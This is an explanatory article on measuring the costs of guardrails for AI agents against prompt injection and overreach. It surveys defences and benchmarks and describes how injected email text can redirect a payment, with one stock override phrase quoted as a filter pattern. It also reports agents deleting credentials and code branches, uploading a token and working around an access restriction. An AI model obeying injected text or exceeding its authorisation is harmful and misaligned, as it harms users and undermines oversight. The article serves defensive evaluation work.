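# Judging whether an agent guardrail is usable in production: the costs that attack success rate leaves out

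## What agent guardrails do and why attack success rate is not enough

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it search a mailbox, edit files, book a flight or move money. A user describes a task in ordinary language and the agent works through it, often with nobody watching each step. An agent guardrail (security papers usually write "defence") is any check, filter, restriction or training added to an agent to stop it from taking harmful actions. Researchers mostly judge guardrails by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. ASR is a sensible measure and makes guardrails easy to rank, but it doesn't capture a guardrail's drawbacks for the people who depend on the agent. A guardrail can reduce ASR to zero while making the agent useless to them.

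### One request, step by step

Take a user who types: "Pay the electricity bill that came by email this week." The agent handles the request in a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break that loop into six steps, two of them optional (a lookup in a reference database and a spell of written reasoning). Without the optional steps and with the bill filled in, it runs like this:

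1. The model receives the request, along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent's developer wrote.
2. The model produces a tool call: the name of a tool and the values to give it, here a search of the inbox for "electricity bill".
3. The software around the model runs the call.
4. The result, in this case the text of the email, joins the model's context, the running text from which it works.
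5. The model produces the next call from everything now in the context, perhaps a transfer of £84 to the account number on the bill. The loop repeats until the agent reports that it has finished.

The request and the system prompt come from people the agent is supposed to obey, but the email in step 4 can come from anyone. An attacker can therefore use it for indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, the attacker might add a line telling the agent to empty the account before it pays the bill. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test suite for such attacks, contains a very similar case. One of its banking tasks asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of its attack goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

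The trick works because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a model reads commands and data as one continuous text. An ordinary program receives them through separate channels, but in a model's input the labels that mark off "system" from "data" are only more text, so a sentence in an email can pass for one from the user. Telling the agent to ignore the email doesn't help, because the agent needs the amount and account number in it. An attacker may not even need text that looks like an instruction. In what Wang and colleagues call parameter manipulation, the agent correctly makes a payment, and the attack changes only the payee. A guardrail therefore has to separate useful content from hostile content inside the same message, and it will sometimes block the useful content or let the hostile content through.

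### Harm without an attacker

The agent can also do damage when the email is legitimate. It might pay the bill and then pay two older ones it finds, or delete the email after paying.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, start with a mild example. A user asks which messages in an inbox could be removed, and the agent returns a list of suggestions after already archiving several threads and deleting a handful of emails. Nothing important is lost, but the user hadn't asked the agent to remove anything. The researchers built 286 tasks in which an agent could either finish the job properly or overstep, and ran four models on all of them, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (a harness is the software that runs the loop around a model). Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The tasks were based on 44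 documented cases of overstepping, so the rate is presumably lower for ordinary requests. The study's comparison between types of pressure is more informative than the overall rate. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the pressure was a malicious injection, so a test suite made up only of attacks would miss the higher rate.

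Completion scores also miss the problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, and one held the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the credentials. The usual scoring would count those runs as successes because the agents also deleted the junk.

Developers report similar incidents from their own internal use of agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature of its coding agent, describes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. It gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake about how far the consequences reach, prompt injection, and a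 model pursuing a goal of its own (which the company said it did not then see in practice). A later Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), adds cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

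The programmer Simon Willison also distinguishes accidental damage from injection, and he worries more about injection. He may well be right to, since an attacker can keep trying until something works. But ASR counts only attacks, so it misses accidental damage, such as an agent deleting the wrong file on its own initiative.

### Where guardrails act

Guardrails differ mainly in where in the agent's loop they step in. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) sort them into four families in *AgentDyn*, a test suite of open-ended tasks. Splitting the last family, system-level defences, in two gives five.

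The simplest guardrail is extra text in the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool result, so that "pay the electricity bill" is again the last thing the model reads before its next step. Spotlighting puts special markers around everything that came from outside. Extra text can also keep an agent from doing more than the user authorized. When Qu and colleagues added a passage stating what the user had consented to, Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions in paired scenarios fell from 17.1% to zero. They take this as a sign that the agent was matching the wording of the passage and had stopped inferring limits for itself, which is a problem for a benchmark but perhaps less of one for a user. The added text uses a little more compute at every step, but the bigger risk is that people trust it while attacks still get through.

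A filter inspects each tool result before the model reads it. Some filters are small classifiers trained to recognise injected instructions, and others use a second language model. How a filter responds to an attack matters as much as whether it detects one. PromptGuard 2, one of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, discards the whole result, so the bill would be lost along with the attack. More precise designs are rare. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and found six that could single out a segment of text or anything smaller. Filters tend to make agents fail tasks because they discard information the agent needs.

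Developers can also train the model itself to follow the user and ignore instructions in data, as with Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. This training need not add a step to the loop, so the user should notice no delay. The drawback tends to be maintenance, since developers have to repeat the training for each new model.

Other guardrails don't restrict what the model reads, but check each tool call before it runs. The check may be a fixed rule (no transfers to a new payee), another model, or a person who clicks "approve". In auto mode, Anthropic uses a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but none of the tool results, which keeps hostile text in those results away from it. Because it checks whether the user authorised the action, it can catch overreach as well as injection. Anthropic acknowledges that when the user never named an identifier,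 the classifier cannot tell where the agent got it. In the bill example, it would have a payment to an account number but no record of where the number came from. Checks on tool calls are prone to false blocks, meaning legitimate actions that the guardrail stops, and to delay when the check is itself a model. Auto mode also uses a probe on incoming text that adds a warning instead of deleting anything, so one product can contain several kinds of guardrail.

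The most restrictive designs fix the plan, or the paths along which data may travel, before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, for example, first turns the user's request into a short program. An email the agent reads later can supply a value to that program but cannot add a step to it. This works for paying a bill because, as Li and colleagues point out, anyone can predict from the request alone that the agent must read a file and then send money. But if the bill says that payment now goes through a web portal, which sends a one-time code by email, the task becomes context-dependent: its next step depends on what the agent finds while working, and the program has no step for it. These designs characteristically fail on context-dependent tasks, but other kinds of defence can fail on them too. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed, of all kinds, cannot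 support such tasks.

### The measures, worked from one table

In this invented example, a team tests an agent without a guardrail on 100 user tasks with no attack and 200 attack cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. The 300 runs produce 1,080 tool calls. Reviewers mark 1,000 of them legitimate and 80 harmful. Of the harmful calls, 60 carried out an attacker's goal and 20 were the agent's own overreach. The team then repeats the runs with each of two guardrails, one selective and one that blocks every tool call. It also passes the original 1,080 calls through each guardrail to see which calls it stops.

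| Count | No guardrail | Selective guardrail | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tasks completed, no attack present (of 100) | 80 | 74 | 0 |
| User tasks completed, attack present (of 200) | 130 | 140 | 0 |
| Attacker's goals carried out (of 200) | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Legitimate tool calls stopped (of 1,000) | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmful tool calls let through (of 80) | 80 | 16 | 0 |

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. The selective guardrail lowers it from 80% to 74%. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while an attack is present. The guardrail raises it from 65% to 70%, because an agent that escapes hijacking can often still complete the user's task. Papers define this metric differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the attack also had no side effects, a condition that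 Li and colleagues do not state in their definition. ASR is the third row as a share of all attack cases, and it falls from 30% to 5%.

The last two rows concern single decisions. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the guardrail blocks, here 20 of 1,000 calls, or 2%. It should always be stated with its unit, because a task takes several calls and one blocked call can make the whole task fail. In this example, the 2% rate per call appears alongside a loss of 6% of tasks. The miss rate (also called the false-negative rate) is the share of harmful actions that get through, here 16 of 80, or 20%. The same guardrail has an ASR of only 5%. ASR divides by every attack attempted, including the 140 that failed without the guardrail's intervention, whereas the miss rate divides only by the harmful actions that the guardrail had a chance to stop. The miss rate also includes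 overreach, which accounts for six of the 16 misses.

The guardrail in the right-hand column blocks everything, so it has the best possible ASR and miss rate, both 0%. Its false-positive rate is 100%, and its benign utility is 0% if every task needs at least one tool call. Nobody would install it, but a table that lists only ASR would rank it first. Li and colleagues recorded the same combination of zero ASR and zero utility for CaMeL on their open-ended tasks.

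Over-defence means lowering attack success by refusing or discarding legitimate content and actions. It is usually partial, which makes it easier to overlook. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, reports a test of the filter PIGuard on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no defence, a fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The filter reduced that to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of more than a third of the work the agent used to finish. Attacks that the benchmark generated still got past the filter in 8.2% of cases.

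A low ASR may have nothing to do with the guardrail. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often fail at the attacker's task just as they fail at the user's. An agent that hesitates to act can also have a low ASR. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports an ASR of zero in trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but in the logs the agent often put off financial actions when the request left details open. The experimenters switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act. Without that change, an agent that never made a payment would have counted as secure.

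### The six costs

Six drawbacks of a guardrail should be reported alongside its ASR. The most obvious is lost tasks, such as an electricity bill that the agent would have paid if the guardrail had not stopped it. False blocks should be counted separately, because a blocked call does not always end the task. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and, according to Anthropic, usually finds another way, so the mistake leads to only one retry. Counting only finished tasks would miss these retries, while treating every block as a lost task would overstate the damage.

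Delay is the extra time the user waits. Computing is the extra processing that somebody pays for, and 33 of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed need some, most often for calls to another language model. Human attention covers approving actions, answering the agent's questions and writing policies. Ten of the 41 rely on a person for such work. Upkeep is the engineering work of fitting a guardrail to an agent and updating it as tools, payees and models change. About half of the 41 plug in from outside the agent's loop, while seven require large changes to the agent's structure.

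## What published papers report about the cost of a defence

Wang and colleagues classified 41 published defences against prompt injection by what each one needs to run. They searched Google Scholar by hand until 20 October 2025, using the queries "prompt injection defense", "LLM agent security" and "LLM agent prompt injection". They included defences designed for plain language models, reasoning that these extend easily to agents. They excluded papers on jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its own safety rules, and papers on agent safety in general. The review therefore doesn't cover guardrails against an agent's own overreach or anything published after the search ended.

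| What the defence requires | Defences (of 41) | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 33 | 18 use another language model, 5 a small trained model, 4 fine-tune the agent's model, 3 probe its internal activity, 1 runs a code interpreter, 2 use other means |
| Changes to the agent | 19 | 8 change the structure of the prompt, 7 make large changes to the agent's structure, 4 replace the model |
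| No changes to the agent | 22 | Plug in from outside the agent's loop |
| A person | 10 | For example, writing policies beforehand or approving transfers of data |
| Tasks fixed in advance | 34 | 5 of these can handle context-dependent tasks if a person helps |

These figures count defences by their design, not by test results. A defence that calls a second language model goes into the first row whether the call adds a tenth to the running time or triples it, and whether or not its developers timed it. The four that fine-tune the agent's model do most of their computing before anyone uses the agent, so fewer than 33 slow down each request. The count of 34 is also a judgement based on design, because a defence that treats the user's prompt as the only source of authority can't approve a step that the user delegated to a file. Wang and colleagues also ran eight defences and recorded time and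 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for), but the counts don't depend on those tests.

The review explains why papers so often leave out costs. Wang and colleagues compared five common benchmarks for prompt injection: AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench (ASB), InjecAgent, BIPIA and OpenPI. Four of them record ASR and utility, and InjecAgent records only ASR. None includes delay, tokens, false blocks or human effort among its metrics, so researchers who need one of those have to build the measurement themselves.

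Even the utility figures overstate how well agents work under a defence. None of the five benchmarks contains context-dependent tasks, so a defence can discard much of what the agent reads and lose few points. Four of the five also score results with fixed pass-or-fail checks. Wang and colleagues argue that these checks miss cases where a defence stops an attack but leaves the agent unable to work.

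The paper also reports that none of the 41 defences protects against attacks on availability, such as trapping an agent in an endless loop, which can run up a bill without stealing anything. For the ten defences that depend on a person, it lists as an open question how willing users are to step in and how well they can write a policy.

### What seven papers from 2026 measured

Seven newer papers illustrate current reporting practice. They are a convenience sample, not the result of a systematic search like the one above, so the proportions are not estimates for the whole field.

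Two of the papers present defences that control what reaches the agent's context. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that writes new detection rules from the attacks it has missed. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands each raw tool result to a short-lived worker agent, which returns only the structured data the main agent asked for.

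Three others check tool calls before they run. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns each step with the instructions in outside text toned down, and blocks any call that the agent no longer makes. SARA, the defence in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), checks whether the user's request and the steps already authorised support the call. Tool-Guard, the defence in *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), protects against attackers who tamper with tool descriptions. It moves any tool whose use looks suspicious into a separate group, where the other tools' descriptions can't influence how the agent uses it.

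*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a defence that works in the operating system and stops individual programs and network connections that don't fit the user's task. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measures the costs of four simple defences and proposes no new one.

In the table, a dash means that the paper's main results give no figure.

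| Paper | Work completed | False blocks | Delay and computing | Human effort and upkeep | Repeated runs and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhowmik | Change in share of questions answered correctly | Share of turns or memories; share of questions affected | Extra tokens, as a percentage | — | 3 runs; 95% intervals and significance tests |
| Shi and colleagues (Tool-Guard) | Share of tasks | — | Seconds per task; total tokens; both with and without attack | — | 5 runs on three models; standard deviation |
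| He and colleagues (AttriGuard) | Share of tasks | — | Seconds and tokens per task, under attack | — | 5 runs; standard deviation |
| Wen and colleagues (AgentSys) | Share of tasks | — | Total tokens | — | — |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (SARA) | Share of tasks | — | Additional inference cost | — | 3 runs for benign utility; mean |
| Kashyap and colleagues (Argus) | Share of runs | Share of benign runs with an alert | Milliseconds to attach, once per session | — | 5 runs per scenario |
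| Liang and colleagues (CAITLYN) | Share of attack cases completed safely | Share of benign texts; share of benign cases | Seconds and dollars, per inspection and per case | Upkeep: tokens spent on writing new rules | — |

All seven papers in this sample give some figure for finished work and some figure for time or computing, but the units don't convert into one another. Readers can't work out from a percentage of extra tokens how many seconds a user waits, or compare either with the milliseconds that Argus needs to attach itself to a running agent. Attaching is also only a small part of what Argus does. During a task it sends doubtful events to a language model for judgement, which takes far longer.

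Only three of the seven papers count false blocks, and they do so per turn, memory, text, case or run. Papers without such a count usually rely on benign utility to show the damage, but benign utility doesn't capture false blocks that the agent works around.

None of the seven papers measures human effort, partly because none of the defences they test requires the user to approve anything. Somebody still has to sort out the legitimate work that a defence stops. Liang and colleagues also require an expert to audit any detection rule before other installations may use it, but they give no figure for the expert's time. Theirs is the only paper in the sample that quantifies any upkeep.

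Papers mostly report uncertainty for their security results. Shi and colleagues and He and colleagues give standard deviations for utility and attack success but not for seconds or tokens. Kashyap and colleagues ran every scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once, which is suitably strict for security, but they give no range for their utility figures.

Much of the paper's utility column also seems to measure utility under attack, though the paper presents it as evidence that Argus leaves benign tasks alone. The paper defines utility as the share of "runs" in which the agent completes the user's task. The benchmark has 126 attack scenarios and 43 benign ones. Several of the published values, such as 98.4% and 77.0%, match a whole number out of 126 but no whole number out of 43 or out of 215 (five runs of each benign scenario).

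Wen and colleagues try to settle the trade-off with a single score, which they call defence quality:

defence quality = benign utility × (100 − ASR) / 100

For the invented team whose agent completed 80 of 100 tasks, the score is 56 without a guardrail (80 × 70 / 100), 70.3 with the selective guardrail (74 × 95 / 100) and 0 with the one that blocks everything. So a guardrail can't get a good score by blocking everything, which is the most obvious way to cheat. But an agent with 80% utility and 25% ASR scores 60, and so does an agent with 60% utility and no successful attacks. Someone whose agent meets one attack a year would prefer the first, while someone whose agent reads hostile email all day might prefer the second. The formula doesn't account for how often attacks happen, or for delay or money.

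### A study that measured only the cost

Bhowmik left attacks out of the study, arguing that almost all of an agent's traffic is benign, so a defence is a constant burden but only occasionally useful.

Bhowmik tests defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a statement into an agent's long-term memory and the agent later retrieves it as fact. The test material comes from LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversations with questions about them. Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five conversations and kept only questions whose evidence fell within those turns. That left 200 questions with an answer and 55 about things the conversation didn't support, which the agent was supposed to decline. The agent went through each conversation turn by turn and stored what seemed worth remembering. For each question, it retrieved the ten most similar memories and answered from them.

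Three of the four defences screen each turn before the agent stores anything from it:

- Sanitisation searches the turn for eight patterns typical of injected text, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- The provenance check blocks turns that didn't come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a language model whether the turn looks suspicious.

The last defence, a reranker, acts after retrieval. It uses a language model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory and withholds those the model rejects. The model's input includes neither the question nor the turn that the memory came from.

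Bhowmik tested the agent with no defence, with each of the four defences alone and with all four together, running each setup three times per conversation for a total of 90 runs. Every run used the same model, memory software, retrieval method and answer prompt. The two defences that need a language model used the agent's own, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a model from a different company graded the answers. An automatic check confirmed that every call in every run reached the intended model and that no turn was missing.

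Bhowmik measured the change in accuracy by comparing results on the same questions with and without the defence. An answer counted as correct if it was right in at least two of the three runs. The change is the share correct with the defence minus the share correct without it, calculated for each conversation and then averaged over the five. Pairing the questions was necessary because undefended accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 80.0% between conversations, which would have hidden an effect of a few points. Token overhead is the number of tokens the defence used divided by the number the undefended agent used. The false-quarantine rate is the share of screened turns or judged memories that the defence blocked. Every block is a false alarm because the data contained no planted content.

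| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Extra tokens | False quarantines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | Includes zero | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | Includes zero | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 9 turns (0.4%) and 101 memories (1.3%) |

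No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy. But the intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points to either side, so a real loss of one or two points could easily have gone undetected. Bhowmik therefore calls the result "no detectable cost" rather than zero cost.

The two zeros for provenance come from a check that could never fire. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the check treated every turn as the user's. The results still show how noisy the measurements are. In one conversation, accuracy moved by 9.1 points even though the defence did nothing, because the agent had stored slightly different memories when the run was repeated. This noise is also why Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain under anomaly detection as a benefit. The detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, and a blocked turn changes what the agent stores afterwards. Two other statistical tests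 found no significant gain.

The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, even though it rejected only 2.2% of the memories it judged, because each question drew on ten memories. Accuracy didn't suffer, so the usual measures would miss this cost. The reranker also rejected the same memories repeatedly, 2.4 times each on average. In a blind audit of 50 rejections, only two had any justification in the memory's content. Another 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. The agent could usually answer from the memories it had left. This kind of test can't show whether it could do so in a task where one missing fact, such as an account number, matters more.

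An earlier version of the same study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the reranker's runs had used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer the questions. Changing the model with no defence in place lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, so the model change accounted for about two-thirds of the reported drop. The remaining 1.5 points could not be distinguished from zero.

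This fault caused no crash and produced plausible numbers, as did most of the others that Bhowmik lists. For example, the earlier code counted a check that kept failing as a pass, which would make any guardrail look less intrusive than it is. Few security papers describe their mistakes in this detail, though many probably make them.

The study is limited as a model for others. Bhowmik left out delay because providers' rate limits distort it, and money because prices change. Both reasons are fair, but someone deciding whether to install a guardrail still needs both figures. The defences are minimal versions of published ideas, so better implementations could have more or less overhead. And because the data contains no attacks, the study can't show whether the defences provide any protection in return for their overhead. For example, sanitisation added no overhead and never fired, but on benign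 traffic that would be true of both a good filter and a useless one.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Papers report different baselines even for the same model and benchmark. Undefended GPT-4o-mini completes 63.54% of AgentDojo's tasks according to Wen and colleagues and 72.46% according to *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*. The first paper used 97 tasks and the second used 92, which may explain part of the gap. The nine-point gap is larger than the drop in task completion reported for many defences, so comparing the defended figure from one paper with the undefended figure from another can show a false drop or hide a real one.

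A defence's loss against the baseline in the same paper can be compared across papers more reliably than its raw completion rate. Both papers also tested CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance. Its completion rates of 29.97% and 40.94% are 11 points apart, but its losses against each paper's own baseline are 33.6 and 31.5 points.

If the undefended baseline is faulty, a defence can even raise the task completion rate. He et al. found that Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.78% of tasks without a defence and 78.26% after it was trained as Meta SecAlign. They attributed most of the gain to formatting. The original model often produced slightly malformed tool calls, for example with a closing brace missing, and the security training happened to fix this. The improvement is real for people who run that model with that software, but it would probably be smaller for anyone whose agent already formats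 its calls properly.

The unit of a false-block rate matters just as much. Bhowmik's reranker has a rate of 2.2% per memory, but the same 169 decisions affect 14.9% of questions. Kashyap and colleagues count a whole benign run as a false positive if Argus raises at least one alert in it, so longer runs have more chances to count. Liang and colleagues report one rate for isolated texts and another for complete cases, using different material for each. One of their three benchmarks has no benign cases, so no rate can be calculated for it. A "2% false-positive rate" may therefore mean that one session in fifty is disturbed, or that a large share of sessions are each disturbed slightly.

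Some papers report a defence's overhead only under attack. He et al. timed AttriGuard and counted its tokens under one type of injection. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the defence appears to add little, as the agent read 12,804 tokens per task with it and 11,924 without it. With Llama 3.3 70B, the count roughly doubled, from 22,770 to 45,419. He et al. explain that undefended Gemini fell for the attack more often and used tokens on the attacker's tasks, which inflated the baseline. Their token counts also leave out the auxiliary models that some defences call, though their timings include them.

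An attack can also distort the timings, because a run is shorter when the guardrail stops the agent early. Liang and colleagues warn that their end-to-end times combine the time the guardrail adds with the time saved by stopping early. Wang and colleagues saw unusually short running times in a defence that refused much of the legitimate work.

Shi and colleagues measured time and token use both with and without an attack. Their undefended agent used 0.84 million tokens on AgentDojo's tasks without an attack and 1.61 million under attack. Most sessions of a deployed agent contain no attack, so the lower number is the right baseline for judging how much a guardrail adds to the cost.

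## Measuring the loss in completed tasks

The loss in completed tasks is the agent's benign utility without the guardrail minus its benign utility with it, which is 6 points for the selective guardrail in the invented example. Published baselines for the same model can differ by more than that, so a team that wants a reliable figure has to measure both utilities itself. Choosing the tasks and running enough of them are harder than calculating the difference.

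### Running the comparison

A sound comparison changes the guardrail and nothing else:

1. Fix the model, the system prompt, the tools, the limit on steps, the scoring rule and the list of tasks.
2. Run every task without the guardrail and without an attack. Reset the mailbox, files and accounts before each run.
3. Run the same tasks with the guardrail switched on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
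5. Run both versions again with attacks in place.
6. Compare the two versions task by task, counting the tasks that only the unguarded agent completed and the tasks that only the guarded agent completed.

Most of the loss in completed tasks that Bhowmik first reported came from a model swap, which shows how easily something other than the guardrail can change between runs. Providers also update hosted models without renaming them, and the model Bhowmik used began behaving differently partway through the project. It's therefore safer to alternate guarded and unguarded runs than to finish one set before starting the other. Resetting the environment between runs matters because the agent's changes carry over, so a bill it paid in one run would already be paid in the next.

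Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. The accuracy of Bhowmik's undefended agent on the same conversation still changed by up to 3.0 points from one run to the next.

The runs without attacks come first because they resemble most real sessions. But a guardrail that does no damage in those runs can still stop the agent from finishing the user's task when an attack appears. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a guard that reads each document and returns a fixed refusal if the document seems intended to override the user's task. The agent had to extract three facts from each of 165 documents containing attacks and 70 harmless ones. One of the models tested, alias3-mini, completed 69 of the 70 harmless cases with or without its guard, so tests on harmless documents alone would have found no loss. On the attacked documents,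 the guard blocked 145 and completed extractions fell from 154 to 17. The agent made an unrequested tool call in 11 of the 165 cases without the guard and in three with it. The guard therefore prevented eight stray calls, some of them possibly harmless, but the agent completed 137 fewer extractions.

### Tasks that an agent can plan in advance

AgentDojo, the 2024 test suite with the bill-paying task, has 97 user tasks set in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office. From the start, it measured benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack. As Bhowmik notes, its original results included a detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%.

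AgentDojo's tasks are short, however. They take 3.49 steps on average, and by Li and colleagues' count, only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan. A defence can therefore do well by holding the agent to its first plan. It can also ignore every instruction in outside text and lose few completed tasks, since the benchmark's emails and files rarely contain one that the agent ought to follow. Li and colleagues think this emphasis was natural when agents were crude and easy to hijack.

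The AgentDyn benchmark is designed to remove both shortcuts. It has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to plan as it goes and contains at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to read. For example, a bank transfer above $500 fails until the agent fetches a one-time code from the user's inbox. When a code upload fails, the error message includes an instruction to download the latest version first or force an overwrite. A filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction would also delete these helpful instructions. The tasks average 7.10 steps and 3.17 applications, compared with 1.38 applications in AgentDojo.

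AgentDyn pairs the user tasks with 28 attack goals to make 560 attack cases. Li and colleagues put the hostile text only where an outsider could plausibly write it. On a web page, they put it in the advertising banner, whereas AgentDojo puts it in the page's own text.

The table gives results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack (of 60) | Utility under attack | ASR |
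|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 32 | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Extra text in the prompt | Prompt sandwiching | 38 | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting | 33 | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Filter | ProtectAI | 0 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 6 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Filter | PromptGuard 2 | 36 | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Trained model | Meta SecAlign | 33 | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| System-level | Tool Filter | 5 | 4.9% | 4.2% |
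| System-level | Progent | 4 | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| System-level | DRIFT | 18 | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| System-level | CaMeL | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two prompt defences let the agent do its work but also let most attacks through. ProtectAI and PIGuard stop nearly all attacks, but also nearly all of the agent's work, because they can't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard 2 seems to do little harm when there is no attack, but when one appears, it discards the whole tool result and utility falls to 20.8%.

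The system-level defences fail for different reasons. Tool Filter picks the tools that the request seems to need and removes the rest, including those that become necessary later. Progent updates permissions as the agent works, but it has trouble assigning them accurately when there are many tools. Its errors accumulate until it has blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second check can approve departures from it. This probably explains why an agent with DRIFT still completes more than half as many tasks as an undefended one.

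Meta SecAlign seems to offer the best balance, and Li and colleagues consider it a much more viable candidate for deployment than the others. But we can't tell from its results how much the security training reduces task completion, because the model it started from, Llama 3.3 70B, completed only six of the 60 tasks, and the defended version completed more than five times as many. The most likely explanation for the original model's low score is the malformed tool calls that He and colleagues found in the same model.

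Li and colleagues describe AgentDyn as small and still far from real-world conditions. The four models in their main results also date from 2024 and 2025. They chose older models because newer ones have probably trained on the standard attack, which is a good reason when measuring ASR but not a strong one when measuring lost work. Their additional results suggest that a better model doesn't prevent the loss of completed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 43 of the 60 tasks undefended and 42 with PromptGuard 2, but only eight with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI or Tool Filter.

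Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation before an unplanned step, so Li and colleagues' test prompt told them to complete every task without asking. This lets an automated test run without interruption, but a user at the keyboard wouldn't count a sensible question as a failure. An agent told never to ask may also be easier to hijack. Both the utility figures and the ASR therefore describe an agent working alone.

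Some of the researchers who built AgentDyn have a stake in its results. Several also built PIGuard and DRIFT, two of the defences in the table, though neither scores well enough to suggest favouritism. But four of them built AgentSys, which they present as an alternative to rigid plans, and rigid plans fail on AgentDyn.

### The same defences on both sets of tasks

About 6% of AgentDojo's tasks need planning during the task, compared with all of AgentDyn's, and most real workloads presumably fall somewhere between. The *AutoDojo* experiments help compare the two sets because they used the same implementations of most defences on both. They included 57 AgentDojo tasks and left out the 40 office tasks because agents often failed to make progress with the long documents. The table shows benign utility for the two models tested on both sets.

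| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 40.0% | 63.2% | 36.7% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 36.7% | 64.9% | 38.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 63.2% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 33.3% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 41.7% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 5.0% |
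| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 1.7% | 35.1% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% | 57.9% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 18.3% | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 43.3% | 59.6% | 25.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | — | 28.1% | — |

Three defences in the table appear here for the first time. Reminder puts a warning in front of every tool result. DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected instructions and return the rest. ROPE tracks where each sensitive value in a tool call came from and blocks the call if any of them came from untrusted text.

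Progent shows most clearly how the choice of tasks decides the answer. With GPT-4o-mini it costs 3.5 points on AgentDojo and 40 points on AgentDyn. Someone who had seen only the first figure would install it, and someone who had seen only the second would not. A team that knows its own mix of tasks can combine the two:

expected loss = (1 − s) × loss on plannable tasks + s × loss on context-dependent tasks

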